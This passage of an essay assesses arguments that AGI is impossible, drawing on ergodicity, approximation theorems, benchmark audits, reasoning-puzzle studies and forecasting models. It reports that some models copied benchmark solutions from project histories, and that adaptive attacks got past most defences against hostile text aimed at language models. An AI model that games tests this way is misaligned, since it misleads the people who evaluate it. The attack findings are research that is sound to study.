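Loosemore also started from complex systems, but he thought experiments could find designs that work. Landgrebe and Smith think no search can succeed. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as computers, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. They define a complex system as one that evolves, depends on its context and never settles into equilibrium, and whose range of possible states keeps changing.

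### Ergodicity

The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at all possible cases at once. Their example is a bottle of water at rest. Over a long time, a single molecule spends equal time in equal parts of the bottle, and a snapshot of all the molecules shows the same even spread.

For a process that is not ergodic, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, for each round, a loss of about 5 per cent. If everyone starts with $100, this is what happens:

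| Rounds | Expected average wealth | Wealth of a player with equal wins and losses | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110 | $90 | 25% |
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 100 | about $13,150 | 52 cents | 14% |
| 1,000 | about $10<sup>23</sup> | practically nothing | about 1 in 7,000 |

The average rises because a few lucky players win enormous sums. Almost everyone else is eventually ruined, so advice based only on the average would be bad for them.

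Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples. The usual mathematical guarantee that the model will also do well on new examples holds only if those examples come from the same distribution as the past ones. People and their surroundings keep changing, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

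But the gamble is non-ergodic and people can model it completely. The table comes from such a model, and anyone can calculate the probability of every possible result after any number of rounds. Landgrebe and Smith foresee this objection and answer that the example is too simple to generalise, because real complex systems lack its recurring patterns, which they call regularity.

That answer may be right about some systems, but it changes the argument. The obstacle is now a lack of patterns, and showing that a process is non-ergodic does not show that it lacks patterns. Human behaviour has many. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models get syntax mostly right, which would be impossible if sentences had no recurring structure.

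They also equate non-ergodicity with a change in the distribution, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it for ever. The long-run share of heads will be 90 or 10 per cent, not the 50 per cent average for the whole bag, so the process is not ergodic. Yet the distribution does not change, and prediction is easy, because the side that comes up more often in the first five tosses correctly identifies the type of coin 99 per cent of the time. A language model similarly uses the start of a document to infer what kind of document it is.

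Sometimes the distribution changes, and a low training error then doesn't guarantee a low error on new data. But this doesn't prove that the model will fail. People also have no guarantee that their experience will prepare them for tomorrow.

### Whether an AI has to copy the brain

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023), Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, rejects the second step, that engineers would have to emulate the brain. He holds that AI aims to find out how much of thinking a computer can do, and that a program need not do it the way a brain does. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

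Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working, because drugs and brain diseases that disturb only part of it can do serious harm. Such harm shows that a brain depends on its parts, but not that everything intelligent must have the same parts. Similarly, a bird flies badly with damaged feathers, but that doesn't mean an aeroplane needs feathers to fly.

Developers of language models did not emulate the brain, so the second step now depends on denying that such models could ever become generally intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith have denied this for years, with dialogue as their main example. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality". They thought the machine-learning methods that had succeeded in translation could not be extended to it.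 The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation, but models with that design now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that this falls short of full generality, but the methods got much further than their argument suggested.

They argue in their book that this limit exists because nobody could collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. There are far too many possible conversations to record, but a learner with a suitable inductive bias, such as a child, does not need them all.

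### How good a model has to be

In passages that Rapaport quotes, the book says that inexact predictions are insufficient for an AGI that is to replace people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport points out that human drivers are not that reliable. A sensible standard for a self-driving car is that it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, even if some of its accidents are of a new kind.

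He adds that every model has to leave things out. A hot-air balloon pilot could not use a description of every atom of gas in the balloon, because the few facts that matter would be lost among the rest. People also act on incomplete models of the world, and an AI that did the same and made about as many mistakes would still be as intelligent as a person.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast emulates the weather. This comparison supports their critics as much as it supports them. A meteorologist cannot predict exactly where a particular storm will be in three weeks, but can run a simulation that produces storms much like real ones. Similarly, the builder of an AGI does not have to predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday. As Rapaport notes, there is no generic human brain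 to copy, and an AI would only need to fall somewhere within the range of human ability.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They say people cannot model such systems well enough even to reproduce the intelligence of a parrot that meets a new situation while foraging and masters it without trial and error. The argument then rests on the fourth step, that nobody can make an adequate model of a complex system, and Rapaport finds two claims in it:

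- Nobody knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- No such method can exist.

The conclusion requires the second claim, but he thinks Landgrebe and Smith's evidence supports only the first. They say they mean "impossible" in the same sense that a general solution to the halting problem is impossible, but they offer no comparable proof. They argue that modelling complex systems mathematically would take discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Expert pessimism is some evidence, but experts can be wrong, as Comte was when he was confident that nobody would find out what stars are made of. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because a perpetual motion machine would break a well-tested law of nature, and nobody has identified a law that an AGI would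 break.

Engineers also build things they cannot fully model. Rapaport mentions steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves use as an example of systems that people cannot analyse completely. Trained networks are another example. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is itself a mathematical model, even if no person wrote it, and that neither optimisation nor people will produce an adequate one. Their reply is consistent, but it makes the dispute about what training can achieve, which people can test.

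### Why brains cope with the same world

If a changing world prevents any system that learns from the past from coping, it should prevent people from coping too, because evolution shaped their brains in past environments and everything they have learned since birth also comes from the past. Yet people do cope with change. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and say that this is what they mean by intelligence.

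This names the ability but doesn't explain it. They are materialists, so they do not claim that the brain contains anything beyond physics. They think the brain can do this because it is a complex system and a computer cannot because it is a logic system. To support that, they would have to identify something the brain's complexity contributes that no program could replace. Rapaport asks whether they are relying on a mysterious vital ability that only living things have.

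People's success with complex systems is also more modest than it sounds. Hardly anyone can reliably predict the stock market, and people caught in a hurricane mostly shelter and wait. People usually cope by noticing what has changed and adjusting, which is easier than predicting. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees through weather it cannot forecast, by measuring the temperature and correcting it. A thermostat is not intelligent, but it shows that a machine can deal with a complex system without an adequate model of it.

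### What a network can represent

Some defenders of AI rely on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved around 1989. In a common version, the network has one hidden layer, and its units apply a continuous function that is not a polynomial. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, as long as the inputs stay within fixed limits.

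A simple case shows why. Suppose a network has to calculate *x*² for values of *x* between 0 and 1:

- Give it nine hidden units that switch from 0 to 1 as *x* passes √0.1, √0.2 and so on up to √0.9.
- Let the output be 0.05, plus 0.1 for every unit that is on.

The result is a staircase that is never more than 0.05 away from *x*². With 99 units and steps a tenth as high, the largest error falls to 0.005. Replacing these on-off switches with units that have a steep S-shaped curve produces almost the same staircase, but makes it continuous, as the theorem requires.

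If intelligent behaviour is a function that turns what someone perceives into what they do, some network could represent it closely. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

- The theorem does not show that training would find the right parameters.
- It applies only within fixed limits, while the real world is open-ended.
- It assumes a stable function, and human behaviour may not be one.

The first objection is correct, and it means no one can derive AGI from the theorem. The other two are weaker. A person's eyes and ears can register only a limited range of signals, and only a limited number of them in a lifetime. The function can also account for someone answering the same question differently on two occasions, if its input includes everything that happened before. Language models already do this on a small scale, because their input is the whole conversation so far, not just the last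 message.

### What a computer can simulate

A deeper reply to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. According to the Church–Turing thesis, an idealised computer can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. In 1985 Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which states that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system realisable by finite means. Ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in theory simulate it.

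Landgrebe and Smith also reply that the principle is a conjecture, which is true, and that a simulation needs the right equations and starting conditions. Nobody could measure the state of the roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles in a brain, let alone its surroundings. This is a good reason not to expect AGI to come from simulating a brain's particles. But they do not claim that a complex system is uncomputable once people know its dynamics, so the barrier they describe is missing knowledge. To show that the barrier is permanent, they would have to show that no coarser description of a brain would be enough. A coarser description seems likely to be enough, because brains keep working while their molecules move at random, and people with very different brains can hold a conversation.

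Their remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of a brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process. A real brain does not predict its environment in that sense either. If the simulation did what the brain does, it would be as intelligent as the brain, even if it could forecast nothing else.

The principle and the theorem concern what is possible in theory. They remove some reasons for thinking that AGI is impossible, but they don't show how to build it.

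### Benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith reject the common view that rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, have already answered their argument. They reply that the scores are unreliable because models may have seen the questions in training (contamination), the tests may contain mistakes, and developers may tune their models to do well on them. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For instance, on one popular site where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

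Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presents an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies had previously been exposed to some of the tasks. A Google model given only a task's ID number reproduced details of the problem and of the correct solution.

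Contamination raises a model's score, but most of the flawed tasks lowered scores because their tests rejected correct solutions. One test failed any program that did not include a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would have scored only about 84 per cent, and the best models had reached 80.9 per cent.

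Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test whose makers tried to limit contamination. Leading models scored about 23 per cent when it came out, compared with more than 70 per cent on the older test. But their October paper leaves out the later gains. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

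That rise is not reliable evidence of ability either. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and stopped recommending the test. On that estimate, models that scored 80 per cent passed some of the broken tasks, which is possible because some tests were too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the test. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of working them out.

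Landgrebe and Smith accept that a faulty test does not show that a model lacks an ability, and that models have also improved on tests that resist contamination.

### Games without instructions

They argue that machines cannot handle sequences of tokens that were absent from their training. They therefore make the testable prediction that AI will fail if developers test it on constantly renewed material held back from training. Taken literally, the argument is already false, because most long sentences that people type into a chatbot have never appeared anywhere before, and the chatbot usually handles them. A fairer reading is that machines will fail when they meet a new kind of problem.

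ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that appeared in March 2026, comes close to the test they ask for. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The AI sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules, what the shapes represent or how to win, so it has to find out by acting and watching what happens. The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time, and it reaches 100 per cent only if the AI completes every level at least as efficiently as the human standard. The organisers keep some of the games private.

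| Date in 2026 | Model and set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, organisers' standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's software | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, special set-up | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7 per cent score, which the model achieved on games from the restricted set. The standard software let the model carry forward any notes it selected. The two higher scores come from Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information the model receives and retains.

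As Constantin's title suggests, it would be wrong to credit the model alone with the 99.9 per cent. But Landgrebe and Smith's claim is about machines, and a model with a harness is still a machine. The objection would matter if the harness contained hints about the games. The improvements that OpenAI described in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), were more general. They came from letting an earlier model keep its previous reasoning, as people do when they play a new game, and condense it when it grew too long.

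Zeng and colleagues built a harness that shows one way a machine can deal with something new. In it, the model writes a program that represents the rules of the game, checks the program against what has happened so far, corrects it, and uses it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 per cent without changing its parameters. Anyone could access these games, so they are weaker evidence about new material than the restricted ones. But the method bears directly on the argument from ergodicity, because the machine makes a new model when it needs one instead of depending only on the model of the past that it acquired in training.

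The results are strong evidence against the prediction that machines will fail on what they have not seen. They are weaker evidence against the wider thesis, because each game has fixed rules that somebody programmed, which makes it a logic system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. Landgrebe and Smith had already explained AlphaGo's success that way. AI has also solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, but mathematics has fixed rules too.

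A harder test would give a machine and a person the same job in a setting that nobody controls, such as running a shop or teaching a class for a year, and compare their results. Landgrebe and Smith's argument implies that the machine will always do worse, however developers train it. Since the person will also make mistakes, the machine's mistakes would support the argument only if they were worse.

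## How to judge an obstacle before the outcome is known

Comparing a machine with a shopkeeper for a year would be good evidence, but people often have to judge an obstacle before anyone has run such a trial. Five questions can help them:

- Does a proof cover the actual case?
- Does anything in nature already do it?
- Would the argument also rule out something that exists?
- Does performance improve as people add resources?
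- Are there routes that nobody has tried?

A proof of impossibility covers only the task it specifies, and people may want something slightly different. A single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR, for example, but nobody needed the network to have only one layer. A forecaster can look for the smallest change to the task that would escape the proof. If engineers would be willing to make that change, for example by accepting an occasional wrong answer, the proof gives little reason to expect failure.

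An example from nature can show that the laws of physics allow a goal, but only if it resembles the goal in the respect that matters. The astronomer Simon Newcomb knew that birds fly when he argued in 1901 against flying machines that carry people. If a bird doubles in length and keeps its shape, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so he expected large flyers to fail. His argument was about size, so birds alone did not refute it. He was wrong because he underestimated speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, and a petrol engine could make a large machine fast enough to fly.

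The third question works because valid reasoning from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. In 1934 the entomologist Antoine Magnan reported a calculation implying that insects could not fly. Since insects do fly, everyone could tell that something was wrong with the calculation before working out that it treated an insect's wings like the fixed wings of an aeroplane. ImageNet is the same kind of counterexample to the Ingenia theorem.

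If performance keeps improving with more money, data or computing power, it has not yet reached any limit. The rate of improvement matters too, because faster computers barely help with a task that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for an input of size *n*. A forecaster should therefore estimate how much of these resources the goal would require if the trend continued. Performance can also look flat while a program is improving. A program that has to get a thousand steps right in a row will almost always fail whether it gets 90 or 99 per cent of single steps right, although it makes only a tenth as many mistakes at 99 per cent.

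It matters whether the failed attempts used different methods, because each failure is mainly evidence against the method used. Ten failures by ten different methods may be better evidence of a hard barrier than a thousand failures by one method.

### What a record of failure is worth

A simple model puts a number on past failure. Suppose each unit of effort has the same chance of success, but nobody knows how large that chance is, and at the start every possible success rate seemed equally likely. If an obstacle has withstood an effort *E*, the probability that it will also withstand a further effort *e* is

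*E*/(*E* + *e*)

Averaged over all the possible rates, the chance that a problem is still unsolved after an effort *E* is proportional to 1/*E*. So if people are about to put in as much effort again as they already have, the odds that they will solve it are even.

How long that takes depends on whether effort is growing. The table compares two obstacles that have each lasted twenty years, one against constant effort and the other against effort that doubled every year and continues to do so:

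| Further years | Chance of lasting, constant effort | Chance of lasting, doubling effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 3% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 50% | about 1 in a million |

With doubling, each year brings about as much effort as all the previous years combined.

However, this model assumes that enough effort always succeeds. Suppose that after the first year of constant effort, somebody had given a 10 per cent chance that the barrier was hard. A hard barrier was certain to survive the next nineteen years, while a temporary obstacle had a chance of 1 in 20. The probability that the barrier is hard is now

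0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/20) = 69%

The chance that the obstacle lasts another ten years rises from 67 to 90 per cent. If effort has been doubling, the probability of a hard barrier reaches 99.999 per cent. Forecasters looking at the same record of failure despite rapidly growing effort can therefore conclude either that a breakthrough is due almost any year or that there will never be one, depending on whether they allowed for a hard barrier at the start.

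The result also depends on when the count begins. If the forecaster had made the same 10 per cent judgement after five years of constant effort instead of one, the probability of a hard barrier after twenty years would be only 31 per cent.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies a more careful version of this reasoning to AGI. It treats the development of AGI as a series of trials, each of which may succeed (Epoch AI, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, 2022). The forecaster chooses when the trials began, how likely the first was to succeed, and what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year or a certain amount of research or increase in computing power. If the trials are the years since 1956 and the first had a 1 in 300 chance of success, the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is about 4 per cent. Defining trials by research or computing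 power gives higher figures, because both have grown much faster than the number of years. Davidson settled on about 8 per cent by 2036, with plausible choices giving anything from 1 to 18 per cent.

Davidson also considered whether AGI is impossible. With the calendar-year assumptions, sixty-four years of failure raise the probability that it is impossible from 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent, far less than the 69 per cent above. The increase is small because someone who expected the problem to take centuries learns little from six decades of failure.

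One objection to the formula is that AI research has no clear first trial, and its later trials don't repeat the first. A year spent writing rules by hand is a different experiment from a year spent training a large network. Another objection is that interest in AI has grown quickly, so most people who ever ask when AGI will arrive may be asking shortly before it does. They should therefore expect it sooner than the formula suggests. The method also deliberately ignores most of what researchers know about particular systems, which is why its assumptions are called only "semi-informative". It is a reasonable starting point for a forecaster who knows little else, but examining the obstacle itself is better when that is possible.

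### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported what looked like a barrier to machine reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They chose four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, with a growing number of discs.
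- **Checker jumping**, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River crossing**, in which *n* actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks world**, which means rearranging stacks of blocks.

A simulator checked every move. Accuracy on each puzzle fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was seven or eight discs. Close to the collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the correct algorithm did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may be meeting "fundamental barriers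 to generalizable reasoning".

In Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Gary Marcus concluded that the chances of models like these reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He also admitted that the argument is weaker because many people make mistakes with eight discs.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment was at fault. A Tower of Hanoi solution uses about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve discs at most, and some models had said they were stopping to avoid a long answer. The river crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution, several models did very well with fifteen discs, though there were few trials.

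The second criticism was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve discs. They answered the first well by pointing out that, with eight discs, the models typically made an illegal move around move 40 of 255, long before they ran out of room. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then let Gemini 2.5 Pro do a few moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight discs. But the number of pairs in the river crossing puzzles was evidently a poor measure of difficulty, since Gemini reliably solved crossings with a hundred pairs and a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

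A sudden collapse does not require a sudden loss of reasoning, because small errors build up over a long task. If each move has the same independent chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is:

| Discs | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

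Real errors are not independent, and Raju and Netrapalli found in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026) that a formula this simple fits badly. In their formula, small errors in how a model attends to earlier tokens add up until they cross a threshold. With only two adjustable numbers, it closely matched the accuracy of three models on most of the eight repetitive tasks tested, across about 200,000 trials. The collapse may therefore be a problem of reliability, which engineers know how to improve.

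Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, improved it by voting. They gave each move of a twenty-disc puzzle to a separate call to a language model, and repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead. If a single call is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, the vote goes wrong with probability

1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup>)

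If each vote has a probability *p* = 0.99 of being right and a move is accepted once it leads by four votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a hundred million. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so the whole solution would be perfect about 99 per cent of the time. The system made every move correctly, using fairly small models. But people had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the result shows that the system can carry out a plan, not that it can find one.

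Newer models still collapse when they work alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro generally got further than the others, but every model failed at the higher levels of most puzzles. The researchers took abrupt failure as a sign of shallow pattern matching. But their paper includes a formula, similar to the one behind the table, which implies that a model that reasons correctly with occasional slips would fail just as abruptly.

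Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, used a different task, in which a model has to find the next term of a hidden logical formula. It gets all the earlier terms and 32 examples, and there are 220 possible answers. They tested two leading models of mid-2026 with and without the ability to run code:

| Earlier terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Opus 4.8 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
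|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

In a separate test, smaller models solved one step with code and then had to solve the next without running any code. They could still see their successful program, but they scored no better than chance. They needed a reliable way to carry out the calculation.

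On all five questions, Apple's result looks like a temporary obstacle. No proof of impossibility applies to it. People can solve the puzzles with pencil and paper, and if mistakes at eight discs counted against AI systems, they would count against many people too. Later models got further, and code and voting offered other ways to solve the puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study reasoning itself. That choice was fair for their purpose, but it makes their results weak evidence about what AI systems will be able to do.

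### A difficulty that has lasted

Adversarial examples have been harder to get rid of. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a neural network misclassify it. An attacker can find such changes with the same calculus that trains the network, by working out how each pixel affects the error and moving every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit takes all of them as inputs, scaled from 0 to 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file allows, can then shift the unit's total by almost 6.

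The best-tested defence is to train networks on such attacks. On a standard set of small photographs, with changes of up to 8/255, the share that a leading network still classified correctly rose from about 44 per cent in 2018 to 74 per cent in 2024. Without an attack, the best networks classify nearly all of them correctly. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who reached the 74 per cent, forecast that more computing power would raise the score slowly, to a plateau near 90 per cent. They estimated that people would score about the same, because some of the changes make a picture look like something else.

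Many other defences failed when someone attacked them properly. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partly. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models with hostile text. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although attacks in the original evaluations had success rates near zero against most of the defences.

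By then the problem had lasted twelve years despite a great deal of research. According to the doubling column of the earlier table, somebody should have solved it long before. It is still not clearly a hard barrier, because performance has improved and no proof rules out a network as robust as people are. But researchers have already tried many of the obvious routes, so this obstacle deserves more pessimism than Apple's puzzles did. The standard of success is also harder to meet because a defence, unlike a puzzle solution, has to work against an opponent who studies it first and looks for the worst case. Companies can relax that standard by limiting how many attempts a user gets, or by having a person approve risky actions.

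### How well people have forecast

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned in the 1960s that early success need not be a first step towards the goal. He compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a tree and reports steady progress towards the moon. This is a serious objection to relying on improvement alone, since the climber does get higher until the tree ends. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, which did not grow into general intelligence. But his warning applies to any early success, including those that did lead to the goal, so a forecaster needs a reason to think that a particular method will stop improving before it reaches the goal.

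Expert surveys are a doubtful guide. In a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of survey respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Nobody can check that forecast yet, partly because it is unclear whether the tools and training methods added since then count as "current approaches".

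An AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023 shows how unstable such opinions are. The combined forecast gave even odds that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. When the 2023 researchers were asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, which is nearly the same achievement, their combined forecast was 69 years later, in 2116.

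The researchers in the survey also expected it to take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, solved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026. Even allowing for the human help, the forecast overestimated the time needed by more than twenty years.

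Mathematicians were surprised too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that one of the results OpenAI released that October was something he had thought "complete science fiction".

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. If a typical problem on the list had been open for fifty years, the survival formula with constant effort would give it about a 1 per cent chance of falling in the next six months, so we would expect one solution rather than 32. The formula had worked tolerably well while the effort was human. It failed when a new kind of effort arrived, which years of human failure had not tested.

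Counts of successes can mislead when nobody reports the number of attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems for less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. The October release was more informative. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372, of which 63 per cent were full solutions. The model therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. It produced many theorems, but someone who saw only the successes would badly overestimate its chance of solving a given problem.

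Lists of things that people wrongly said AI could never do have the same fault. A claim gets onto such a list only after AI has refuted it, so we can't tell from the list what share of all such claims were wrong. Someone could make a similar list of overconfident promises about AI. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said people should stop training radiologists because machines would be better at the job within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. A fair test needs a list drawn up before the results were known. The 2023 survey was such a list, and djbinder's ranking comes close because it depends on how often papers mention a problem, not on whether AI solved it.
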